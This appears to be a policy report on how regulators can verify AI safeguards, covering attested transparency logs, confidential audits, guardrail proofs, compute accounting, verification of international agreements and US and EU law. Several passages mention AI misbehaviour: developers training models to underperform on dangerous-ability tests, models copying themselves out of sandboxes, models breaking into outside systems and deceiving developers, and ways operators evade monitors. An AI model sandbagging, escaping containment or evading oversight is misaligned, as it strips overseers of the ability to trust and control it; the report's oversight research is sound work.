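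These flaws mainly weaken Apple's defences against abuse of the service, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token. The more important result for a regulator is that the published code and the live service behaved differently. Dittmar and colleagues concluded that the signature check existed but did not seem to be switched on. An accurate log can still fail to reveal this, because it identifies a release but not which of its checks are active.

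Outsiders also cannot rebuild the software from source and compare fingerprints, because Apple has published only part of the source code and its builds are not reproducible. A researcher can match a server to a published image, but then has to analyze the compiled program to work out what the image does.

### Google's and WhatsApp's versions

Google and Meta have built similar systems for their own users. Google's Private AI Compute runs Gemini models for features on its phones, and WhatsApp's Private Processing lets Meta's models summarise encrypted messages.

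| | Apple PCC | Google Private AI Compute | WhatsApp Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the log identifies | All code on the servers | Application programs | Programs, models, prompts, approved processors and withdrawn versions |
| Who keeps the log | Apple | Google | Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company |
| What the user's device checks | The server's attestation against the log | That the server holds a key Google gives only to attested servers | The server's attestation and Cloudflare's signatures |
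| What outsiders can examine | All server images and some source code | In late 2025, only what Google let auditors see | Programs, for eligible researchers, but no models or prompts |

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says Google records each program's fingerprint before the program handles any traffic. But Google's internal systems determine whether a server has passed attestation, and the device accepts the result. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues reviewed the system for the security firm NCC Group in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (2025). They spent 100 person-days on the review and reported 11 findings, none rated above medium risk. They judged that Google had protected data well against rogue employees, but that "Google, as a whole organization" could still expose it.

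Their review of the log found that only Google, and auditors it gave internal access, could check whether the running programs were genuine. Google has said it plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. Anderson and colleagues also looked at more than 370 services that the programs could send data to. Google acknowledged that these lists of destinations mainly prevent accidents and that a malicious program could ignore them. In the agent service, by contrast, the cloud company's firewall blocks a forbidden connection whatever the agent's program does.

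WhatsApp's app makes the check itself but relies on an outside company, Cloudflare, for the log. Cloudflare timestamps and signs each entry, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026). The log does not use a Merkle tree, so users have to trust Cloudflare not to rewrite it or show different people different versions. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), an audit by the security firm Trail of Bits, lists this reliance on a single party's honesty among its findings.

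Meta handles old versions well. Approval of the base system image expires within weeks, and approval of a model expires within months. Meta publishes a list of withdrawn versions every three hours, and each list is valid for 24 hours. Servers must include a valid list with their attestation, so an operator could not keep using a withdrawn version for much more than a day. An authority that approves reference values could withdraw them in the same way.

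Two firms audited the WhatsApp system before its launch. NCC Group's *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16. One finding was that the host could have added network connections to the protected virtual machine and used them to extract private data. A regulator checking a limit on outbound traffic would want to know about this kind of fault.

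Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Inference and found 28 issues, eight of which it rated high severity. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the virtual machine loaded some settings after the hardware had measured its software. A malicious Meta employee could have used those settings to load code that recorded every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. Meta now restricts the settings. It fixed 16 issues completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed.

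Meta's system was designed to be verifiable, but the two audits found serious faults that a log alone would not have revealed. Meta fixed them before users sent any data.

### What an authority could withhold

PCC's users can enforce Apple's promise because they hold the data the servers need. A regulator of the agent service has no such data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* divides an AI service among a data owner, a model owner and a service provider. A regulator is none of these, so it would usually have to require one of them to withhold something on its behalf.

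For the agent service, the hospitals that own the records are the obvious candidates to make this check. Their software could encrypt each record so that only a server whose logged image contained the traffic filter could read it. Because each hospital would make the check for itself, the operator could not get around it by persuading a single key holder to make an exception. The hospitals would have to keep the records encrypted everywhere else, because an operator with a readable copy could use it on any machine.

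The authority could also run the kind of key service described in the previous section and hold the model's decryption key there. Intel's *What's new* describes a verifier, separate from the cloud company, that issues tokens for releasing keys. Holding the key would give the authority power only over an operator that gets its model from someone else, because a developer that trained its own model already has an unencrypted copy. A failure of the key service could also interrupt work at every hospital that used the agent.

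A licence is easier to impose but does not stop a machine from running. The authority could strengthen it by issuing it as a signed certificate that lasts a week and names the approved releases. Customers' software would check the certificate before sending data, much as an iPhone checks the log. If the operator stopped logging its releases, the authority would not renew the certificate, and customers' software would stop sending data within a week.

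None of this restrains a company that runs its own model on its own data for its own purposes. Anthropic's test environments were close to this case, since Claude could reach the internet from them without any customer first sending them anything.

The authority would also have to decide what a release needs besides a log entry, because a harmful program can be fingerprinted and logged too. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) proposes adding signed reviews by the developer, outside firms and the wider community. Hospitals could use such signatures to enforce the split, suggested in the TikTok case, between limits and ordinary updates. Their software would accept any logged version of the agent's software but require the authority's signature on changes to the traffic filter.

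A log is less useful for checking the language model, which reviewers cannot judge by reading code. WhatsApp's log identifies each model by its fingerprint, but Meta keeps the models private, so outsiders can see that a model has changed but not how. This would still help an authority that had tested the agent's model in March. It could store the model's fingerprint with the test results and ask for new tests if the log showed a different fingerprint in September.

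## Prototypes and proposals for proving AI safeguards to an outsider

An authority that stores a model's fingerprint with its test results first needs results it can trust. It could run the tests itself, but the developer may refuse to hand over the model's weights. The authority may also want to keep its questions secret, since a developer that knew them could train the model to pass. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) propose running the test in a trusted execution environment that neither side can see into and having the hardware sign the result.

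### A test that both sides can keep secret

The environment starts from a published system image and includes a new public key in its attestation. The developer and an outside auditor each check the attestation and use the key to encrypt what they send. The developer sends the model, and the auditor sends the test program and the questions, which it has agreed with the regulator beforehand.

Software inside the environment decrypts everything, fingerprints the model, test program and questions, and runs the test in a sandbox so that code hidden in the model or the test program can't tamper with the record. Only one overall score comes out. The hardware signs a statement linking that score to the three fingerprints, and the software publishes the statement in a public log. The developer and the auditor don't have to trust each other, but both have to trust the hardware's maker.

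Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, a service that closes off part of a rented machine even from the machine's own administrator. They tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, ToxicChat checks whether the model produces toxic text, and the third scores the model's summaries.

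| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU answers correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Summary score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

By Schnabl and colleagues' own prices, inference in the enclave costs about 48 times as much as on a GPU. They report 21.7 times, but that figure is for the processor without the enclave, and the enclave roughly doubles the cost. A 200,000-token test would cost about $12 and take about 30 hours in the enclave, against 24 cents and 17 minutes on the GPU. An authority could accept that for an occasional test of a small model, but no company would serve its customers that way.

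Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU, because Nitro Enclaves did not support them. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with confidential GPUs to cost as little as five times the ordinary price. NVIDIA's more recent test found that its confidential mode reduced speed by about 4% on average, so even that estimate now looks pessimistic.

The signed statement proves that a particular model got a particular score on particular questions. An authority still has to decide whether the questions measure anything it cares about. The score also doesn't show whether the model performed as well as it could. This matters most in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score is the good result and a developer might train its model to do badly.

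### From the audited model to the one that answers

A developer could pass the audit with one model and then serve customers another. To prevent this, Schnabl and colleagues have the developer serve the model from a second trusted environment. Before accepting any prompts, this environment fetches the audit's signed statement from the public log and includes it in its own attestation. It then fingerprints the loaded model and shuts down if the fingerprint differs from the audited one.

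Each answer comes with another signed statement linking the prompt, the answer, the model and the audit score. A hospital that received a dangerous answer could show the regulator this statement as evidence that the audit had missed something. The check also catches honest mistakes, such as an engineer deploying the wrong version.

The design lets a developer audit a compressed model and serve the full one, a gap that the authority should close. The enclave had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed it by storing its weights less precisely. The hardware can sign a statement that the compressed model came from the full one, but the two don't behave identically. In the prototype, the full model on the GPU scored 58.9% on MMLU and the compressed one scored 51.4%, though differences in how much text each could take in also affected the scores. A full model might likewise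 have a dangerous ability that its compressed version lacks. Confidential GPUs have more memory, so an authority could now often insist on testing the exact model that customers will use.

The fingerprint also doesn't cover the tools and standing instructions that an operator adds. The same audited model could answer questions for one hospital and send emails on its own for another.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

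The operator of the agent service gets its model from another company, so it could not provide such an audit without that company's help. But it can prove something about the software it runs around the model. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows how an operator can prove that a guardrail checked a response. A guardrail is a program that examines an agent's inputs, answers or actions and blocks those that break its rules.

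The operator puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program, which every input and answer must pass through. The trusted execution environment measures the wrapper when it starts. The operator loads its own agent only after this measurement, and the agent's instructions stay private. For each answer, the hardware signs a statement containing the wrapper's fingerprint and a single fingerprint of the question and answer together. The user checks the wrapper's fingerprint against the published source code and the other fingerprint against the conversation.

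Jin and colleagues tried this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, using GPT-5.1 as the model and AWS Nitro Enclaves as the hardware. They altered the guardrail's code ten times and the signed statement and the answer 100 times each, and the user's check caught every alteration. They report that the protected version was 34% slower on average, but the four delays they measured ranged from 25% to 38%, with a simple average of 30%. Producing a signed statement took another tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds.

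The protected machine cost 18.5 times as much as a typical unprotected machine that could run the agent, mainly because the enclave has to hold the guardrail and all the software it depends on in memory. It cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, or about $140 a month, so a hospital's supplier would hardly notice the increase.

Jin and colleagues firmly warn operators not to advertise the proof as proof of safety, because guardrails make mistakes. In the team's tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of its alarms were false. A dishonest operator can also study the guardrail's public source code and find wording that gets past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that offers misleading advice and still presents a valid proof.

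The wrapper might also have a flaw that lets the agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the operator's private part to text instructions, which can't run as programs. They let the user decide whether to trust outside services that the agent calls, including the model itself.

A regulator could make the method more useful by choosing a simpler rule than "block unsafe messages". The wrapper can also check the agent's actions, so the operator of the agent service could set the wrapper to refuse every database command except a read. This rule leaves much less room for error than judging whether a message is unsafe. It would back up the read-only credential, and the operator could prove to the regulator that the rule was in place for any given answer.

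### Machines that nobody declared

All these proofs come from machines the operator has chosen to show the regulator. The operator could produce a valid proof for every answer hospitals receive while running a second copy of the agent, without the guardrail, on a machine the regulator doesn't know about.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat this as half of the whole problem. They ask how one state could check that another was following agreed rules on AI, and they split the task into four parts. The inspecting side has to establish that:

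1. the declared work is what it claims to be;
2. this work follows the rules;
3. the declared machines aren't also doing something else;
4. there are no hidden machines.

Someone who wants to cheat only has to succeed at one of these. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching each of the first three kinds of violation but only a 20% chance of finding hidden machines, a rational cheat would hide machines. The chance of detection would then be about 20%, and better attestation of the declared machines would not raise it.

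Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each would in principle cover all four parts, so the scheme could still work if one layer failed.

| Layer | What it would catch | Readiness, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips, which sign records of their work | False descriptions of declared work; unrecorded work on known chips | Some features are already common, but probably not secure enough |
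| Network taps, which copy samples of the data passing between chips | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Sensors for power use and similar signs, plus repeat runs of samples of the work | More activity than the declared work explains; results that can't be reproduced | Technical problems unsolved; sensors and trusted computers still to build |
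| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that employees know about and report | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews with staff | Violations that employees reveal by accident or through conflicting stories | Simple and familiar; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres and secret projects, even without cooperation | In use already; other countries can't easily check the findings |

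The technical layers need extra measures to cover hidden machines. Inspectors could follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction, or manufacturers could build chips that block forbidden work wherever they are. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images useful but too easy to evade to rely on alone.

The layers also make one another harder to evade. A state could hide a data centre from satellites by building it underwater, but few companies know how to do that, and their employees might talk. Secret work on a large model could leak in the same way, because so many people are involved. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues expect this safeguard to weaken as AI takes over more of the work and fewer people know what a company is doing.

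The proposal deals with thousands of AI chips running for months, so the agent service is far too small for most of its methods. A few machines would fall within the sensors' margin of error, and two or three loyal engineers could keep such a small operation secret. Baker and colleagues think only the chip features and network taps might work at a smaller scale. A regulator looking for an undeclared copy of the agent would do better with cloud companies' customer records and whistleblower rewards large enough to tempt one of those engineers to report it.

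### Receipts that have to add up

Finding undeclared work on declared machines depends more on record-keeping. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip. It would sit between the chip and the outside world, inside an enclosure that erases the processor's secret keys if anyone breaks in.

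The guarantee processor would sign a receipt for each piece of work, recording which data went in, what came out and how many operations the chip performed. Other guarantee processors could combine these receipts into broader ones. If three chips had worked on the same model, a combined receipt could show that their total number of operations was below some limit without revealing what each chip did.

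Receipts can also help rule out secret work on a set of chips, a method Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting. If the receipts account for everything the chips could have done in a month, those chips had no capacity left for secret work.

Suppose the agent's operator declared 64 AI chips of this kind. In a 30-day month, each is available for 720 hours, which makes 46,080 chip-hours in total. The operator hands over these receipts:

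| | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Running the agent | 31,000 |
| Testing new software | 5,000 |
| Idle | 8,640 |
| Total on receipts | 44,640 |
| Available | 46,080 |
| Missing | 1,440 |

The missing hours equal two chips working all month, or all 64 working for 22.5 hours. The gap isn't necessarily a violation. Two chips may have broken down, for example, or the operator may have lost some files. But a working guarantee processor would issue receipts even for idle time, so the operator would still need to explain the gap.

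The regulator should ask for each chip's receipts separately. If two chips account for the whole gap, an inspector can examine them. If all 64 chips stopped issuing receipts on the same evening and resumed the next evening, a hardware fault is much less likely.

Even when the hours add up, the regulator still has to know what the chips did during that time. Petrie and colleagues would count operations as well as time, since a chip could do an hour's declared work in half an hour. They acknowledge that an operator might still smuggle in outside computing power, for instance by disguising another machine's results as training data, but they think this problem is probably solvable.

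Without guarantee processors, an inspector would have to estimate the work from outside, mainly from the chips' power use. A 5% error in that estimate would be 2,304 chip-hours in this example, enough to hide three chips running all month. Baker and colleagues therefore expect sensors to detect only large violations.

The sum also depends on the operator's own count of 64 chips. A 65th chip in another building would add nothing to either side of the account, so the receipts would still balance. Someone independent of the operator has to count the chips, for instance by using the manufacturer's sales records or walking through the building.

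### Cost, secrets and power

Building all this into hardware could be very expensive. Baker and colleagues note that replacing four million of NVIDIA's H100 chips, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. Sensors and network taps could go onto existing machines, but a precise check might need one for every chip. One per rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Petrie and colleagues suggest starting with locks, seals and cameras and adding better hardware as companies replace their chips anyway. That approach could work for a regulator that only has to check a few data centres, but a treaty between rival states would probably need more.

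Developers also worry that inspectors will steal their models. The usual proposal is to let only a pass or a fail leave the protected machine. This protects the weights well, because each answer carries one bit of information. Even a million answers would reveal only 125 kilobytes, while a large model's weights can fill a terabyte. It protects ideas less well, since a valuable training method might fit on a page. Companies would also find it hard to correct or appeal a "fail" that came with no explanation. Baker and colleagues suggest releasing a small, fixed amount of extra detail, or using AI auditors whose memory the inspectors can erase afterwards.

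Dependence on chip makers is harder to remove. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts. But every machine would then hold the model and the questions, and a flaw in any one of them could leak both. Baker and colleagues prefer to do the checking on separate devices, made by a company the inspecting side chooses. Their proposal is meant for rival states, where a government might order its chip maker to cheat. A national regulator can usually assume that NVIDIA won't risk its business to protect one customer. A developer that designs its own chips, as Google does, would be protecting itself, so the regulator can't rely on the same assumption.

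The most serious worry is that governments will misuse the hardware. A chip that can sign receipts could also be designed to run only with a current licence, so whoever issued the licences could switch it off. Ansari warns that such controls would give a few chip-producing countries power over everyone else, and that large AI companies or authoritarian governments could use them against competitors and critics.

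Petrie and colleagues reply that chips set up only to verify, with no ability to block anything, would give states no new coercive power. If governments wanted chips to enforce rules, each rule could require approval from several governments, and some kinds of computing could always remain permitted.

The first part of that reply is weaker than it looks, because software limits the chip to verification, and that software can change. Petrie and colleagues concede that early versions probably couldn't restrict what a future update contains. They propose leaving out any means of forcing an update on the owner. But an owner who refuses updates also misses security fixes, and an authority would soon stop trusting receipts from a processor with known flaws.

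### What exists and what needs research

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature. By these ratings, the mechanisms that authorities could use now are mostly ordinary, such as cloud billing records, rough monitoring of power use and physical inspection.

Software is also available that recognises AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signs. It has reached 95% accuracy in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to disguise their work.

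Ansari places chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers, and attestation built on commercial hardware in the near term. The registries and identity checks would help most with undeclared machines. Guarantee processors and their receipts still need research, as does attestation that can withstand a hostile state. He also describes a system that would block a large training run until several parties had approved it with their keys, which he rates as speculative.

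One of these ratings may already be too cautious. Ansari, citing a source from early 2025, gives the lack of support for multiple GPUs as the main limitation of attesting AI workloads. NVIDIA's documents now describe protected groups of up to 72 GPUs. That is far too few to train the largest models, which takes thousands of chips, but it could be enough for a service that only runs such a model.

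Tests inside protected hardware are more developed than receipts. Besides the two prototypes, Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. However, *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes checking compliance information without direct access as an "open problem".

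Research funding has been scarce. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for guarantee processors in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million, announced in 2025, for a wider range of hardware mechanisms. Ansari advises governments to fund this research before passing laws that assume it has succeeded, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility.

Petrie and colleagues also propose using government purchasing to create demand, for example by adding tamper protection and attestation to FedRAMP's requirements. FedRAMP could require attestation fairly soon, since cloud companies already sell it. Tamper protection would take longer because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, no existing standard suits AI chips.

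## What current law and bills let authorities inspect

An authority can demand the evidence described so far only if a law or a contract entitles it to. The main AI laws in force in December 2026 mostly entitle authorities to documents and incident reports about large models, and contain little about the machines that AI systems run on. Three bills in the US Congress would give the government more access.

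| Instrument | Main duty | Who checks what | When | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | State officials read documents and reports | Yearly framework review; risk summaries normally every three months | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act's rules for the largest general-purpose models, in force | Reduce serious risks; secure the model; report incidents | The EU's AI Office can demand information and test the model | On request | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
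| White House accord, voluntary | Set up internal controls; hire an outside auditor | The company's auditor | Hiring by 31 December 2026; no date for results | None |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Meet government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company test models | Before internal or external deployment | Civil penalties; blocked release |
| MONITOR Act, bill | Get approval for advanced models | Independent verification organisations evaluate models | Before release | No approval, no release |
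| Revised FRONTIER Act, bill | Undergo evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations evaluate models | Ongoing assessments in the July version | Government can block dangerous models |

All six are aimed mainly at companies that develop advanced models. The operator of the agent service rents its model from such a company, so these duties would mostly not apply to the operator.

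### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights and manage the dangers of using their models internally.

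This last duty can make a declared limit legally binding. If a developer's framework states that its cybersecurity tests run without internet access but they run online, the developer has broken its own framework and may owe a penalty. But SB 53 does not require developers to declare such a limit, and it mentions neither network isolation nor attestation. If a developer promises only "appropriate safeguards", the state has very little to enforce. A developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

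SB 53 gives no official the right to enter a data centre or query a machine. The attorney general can use ordinary subpoenas, but only after someone becomes suspicious. Incident reports may not help much. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the definitions of a "critical safety incident" in California and New York generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, though they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A developer that found its test machines had been online for three months, with no such harm, would probably have nothing to report.

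The Carnegie Endowment's report on carrying out the law, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The report concludes that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation and assessment, and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the 13 authors has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports.

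They also list the frameworks' level of detail among the state's early decisions. That decision may matter more than any other for limits on an environment.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with transparency because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. That is a good reason not to prescribe in law how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but a much weaker reason not to set rules for firewalls and database permissions, which work much as they did before AI agents existed.

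California may go further. In November 2026, the governor's office published recommendations that include baseline standards set by the state, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The recommendations are not yet law.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act gives the AI Office, part of the European Commission, considerably more power than SB 53 gives California. Article 91 lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model if that information isn't enough or if the Office wants to investigate a serious risk. The Office can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer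 to restrict a model or take it off the market.

The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access or giving misleading answers, even if the model turns out to be fine.

Still, Article 92 is about models, so the best way to get evidence about an environment is probably to combine Articles 55 and 91. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack, and Article 91 lets the Commission ask for whatever it needs to check this. The Commission could ask for the firewall rules around the servers that hold the weights, but it would have a harder time justifying a request for the rules around an agent that has no access to the weights.

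The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show compliance, is more specific. Its security measures include sandboxes that reduce the risk of a model copying itself to outside systems, a record of every device that holds unreleased weights, and attested trusted execution environments that protect those weights in use. Signatories may choose other measures that achieve the same goals.

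The Code mentions both isolation and attestation, but mainly to stop people or models from stealing weights. A model could break into an outside company without defeating that purpose, as long as its weights stayed where they were. Developers send the AI Office a written report on each model, and normally update it at least every six months for their most capable models. The Code doesn't require them to send a stream of attestation reports or configuration data.

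The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models begin on 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, chiefly the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and some medical products, but it did not propose changing when these enforcement powers begin.

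Those high-risk rules could matter more to the agent service than any rules about models. National market surveillance authorities, which check products for compliance with EU law, can make unannounced on-site inspections, and the AI Act lets them use this power remotely. If the agent counted as high-risk, an authority could plausibly ask to see the live firewall rule, but an agent that only looked up records for hospital clerks might well not count.

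### The White House accord and three bills

In September 2026 the White House and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed on 3 December with the Super Intelligence Force, the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

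A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, since the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The scope of the audit is also unsettled. The Chinese technology outlet IT Home, in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), points out that nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor. If these areas exclude test environments, an auditor could meet every requirement without inspecting a firewall.

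The auditors may later work to standards written by the industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, may let companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations had already written to the Senate calling for binding standards set by the government and for mandatory, independent audits.

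Congress has three main proposals of this kind, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. The proposal covers testing and safety standards, incident reporting, civil penalties, and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

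The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require a company to set and obey limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", much like the declared limits of the agent service. Computing power is the obvious input. CAISI would then have to check whether a company was staying under its cap, and would face the same difficulty with undeclared machines as an inspector checking the 64-processor limit.

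Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, although the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately. If the draft passed on 1 January 2027, most of it would apply from July 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest weakness.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The older FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft that would have required audits of the largest developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The version introduced in July, H.R. 9925, kept independent audits and added "ongoing assessments", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill without her Republican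 co-lead, Jay Obernolte, though the two are still talking.

In August, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, which he cosponsors, according to Kelley (2026) in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. This was the clearest sign of congressional interest in the environments where models run. Hashim and colleagues mention no containment rule in their comparison of the current bills. A useful rule would require containment and specify the evidence needed to show it, because intending to contain models, as Anthropic did in its test environments, doesn't guarantee that they are contained.

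### Resident examiners or hired auditors

The SAFE AI Act would station government examiners inside AI companies, as US regulators already do at nuclear plants and large banks. The other two bills would rely on independent verification organisations, and under the accord each company hires an auditor.

Access is the strongest argument for resident examiners. An examiner who works in the building can ask to see the firewall rule at short notice, before anyone has had time to change it, and can look at models the company uses internally but has not released. An outside auditor sees only what its contract allows. ARI and its co-signatories make this point about voluntary transparency in general, saying it will "reach only as far as tech companies will allow".

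But this is partly an argument for legal powers, which Congress could also give to private auditors. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls for a law requiring "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, which the senator describes as one of the most promising ideas he has heard. A monitor who worked on site and had a statutory right to see everything would have most of an examiner's access, regardless of who paid the monitor's salary.

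Supporters of private verifiers have the better case on expertise, at least for now. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance group Fathom, argues that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, he calls for a "competitive market of independent verifiers" that are accountable for real-world outcomes. Private firms can also hire quickly and pay well, whereas FedRAMP's director described federal hiring as broken. But if developers choose their verifiers, the verifiers may compete to be easy to work with, a pressure also seen in the GCC High case. Competition would work better if the regulator assigned the verifiers and published how often each one missed a fault that someone else later found.

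The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private testing industry built from scratch. It also warns that a rule requiring tests before release is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with releases. An understaffed examiner would either delay every new model or approve models without testing them properly.

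Companies worry about protecting their secrets under either system. An examiner would learn about unreleased models and training methods that competitors would pay for, and might leave to work for one of those competitors. An auditor might do the same, and may also be working for several developers at once. The government has some advantages, since its examiners can hold security clearances and compare what they find with classified intelligence. But the public may lose out if the findings are never published. Examiners who spend years in one company may also come to see things its way, which is a reason to rotate them among companies.

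The largest developers could easily cover the cost of on-site examiners through a fee. Eight examiners at each of five companies would be 40 people, more than FedRAMP's whole staff. On-site examiners would be impractical for the agent service, which runs on a handful of machines and is one of perhaps thousands of similar services. For operators like that, an authority needs evidence it can get without a visit, and a few unannounced tests.

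### An evidence requirement for the agent service

The following text, which no law contains, is a sketch of what an authority could require from the operator, using methods that mostly exist already.

1. **Limits and scope.** The operator files its three limits in exact terms: outbound connections only to 203.0.113.10 on port 443, at most 64 processors in total across all accounts, regions and suppliers, and read-only access to one named database. It lists every machine, account and copy of the agent, including test copies.
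2. **Hourly evidence.** Each hour, the authority's own program reads the firewall rules, the number of running processors and the database permissions through read-only accounts. The cloud company and the database's owner send their change logs straight to the authority. Each month, the cloud company confirms which accounts the operator holds.
3. **Tests.** Twice a week, at times the operator can't predict, a probe on the agent's machine tries several forbidden connections and an edit to a dummy record. It also tries the permitted connection, which should work. Once a year, an assessor chosen by the authority tries to get around all three limits.
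4. **Notice.** The operator needs approval before it loosens a limit or changes who can alter one. It gives notice before it adds an account, a copy of the agent, a new tool or a new model. In an emergency it may act first and report within 24 hours. It reports any breach of a limit within 24 hours, whether or not anyone was harmed.
5. **Missing evidence.** After three missed hourly readings in a row, the operator has four hours to explain and the authority runs the probe. If readings have not resumed after 24 hours, the database's owner stops renewing the agent's credential and the cloud company blocks its outbound traffic. Service resumes when a full check passes.

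The threshold of three missed readings in a row keeps the authority from investigating every harmless failure. Suppose 1% of readings fail for harmless reasons, independently of one another. About seven of the 720 readings in a 30-day month would go missing, but the chance that any three given readings in a row all fail is 0.01³, or one in a million, so a run of three would start by chance only about once a century. In practice, though, failures cluster, because one broken connection can stop every reading for an afternoon, so the first consequence of a run of three is a question and a test.

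An operator could exploit the threshold by blocking two readings and opening the firewall in between. The change logs are there to catch this.

The last clause is the most likely to cause trouble. Bureau of AI observes that it is easy to write emergency powers into a law but harder to settle what evidence triggers them, who may act and whether anyone has tested the procedure. Here the trigger is a number of hours, and the database's owner and the cloud company know in advance what they have to do. But hospitals that rely on the agent would lose it after a day without evidence, even if a fault in the authority's own program caused the gap. They would need another way to look up records, and the authority should rehearse the cut-off with them at least once before using it.

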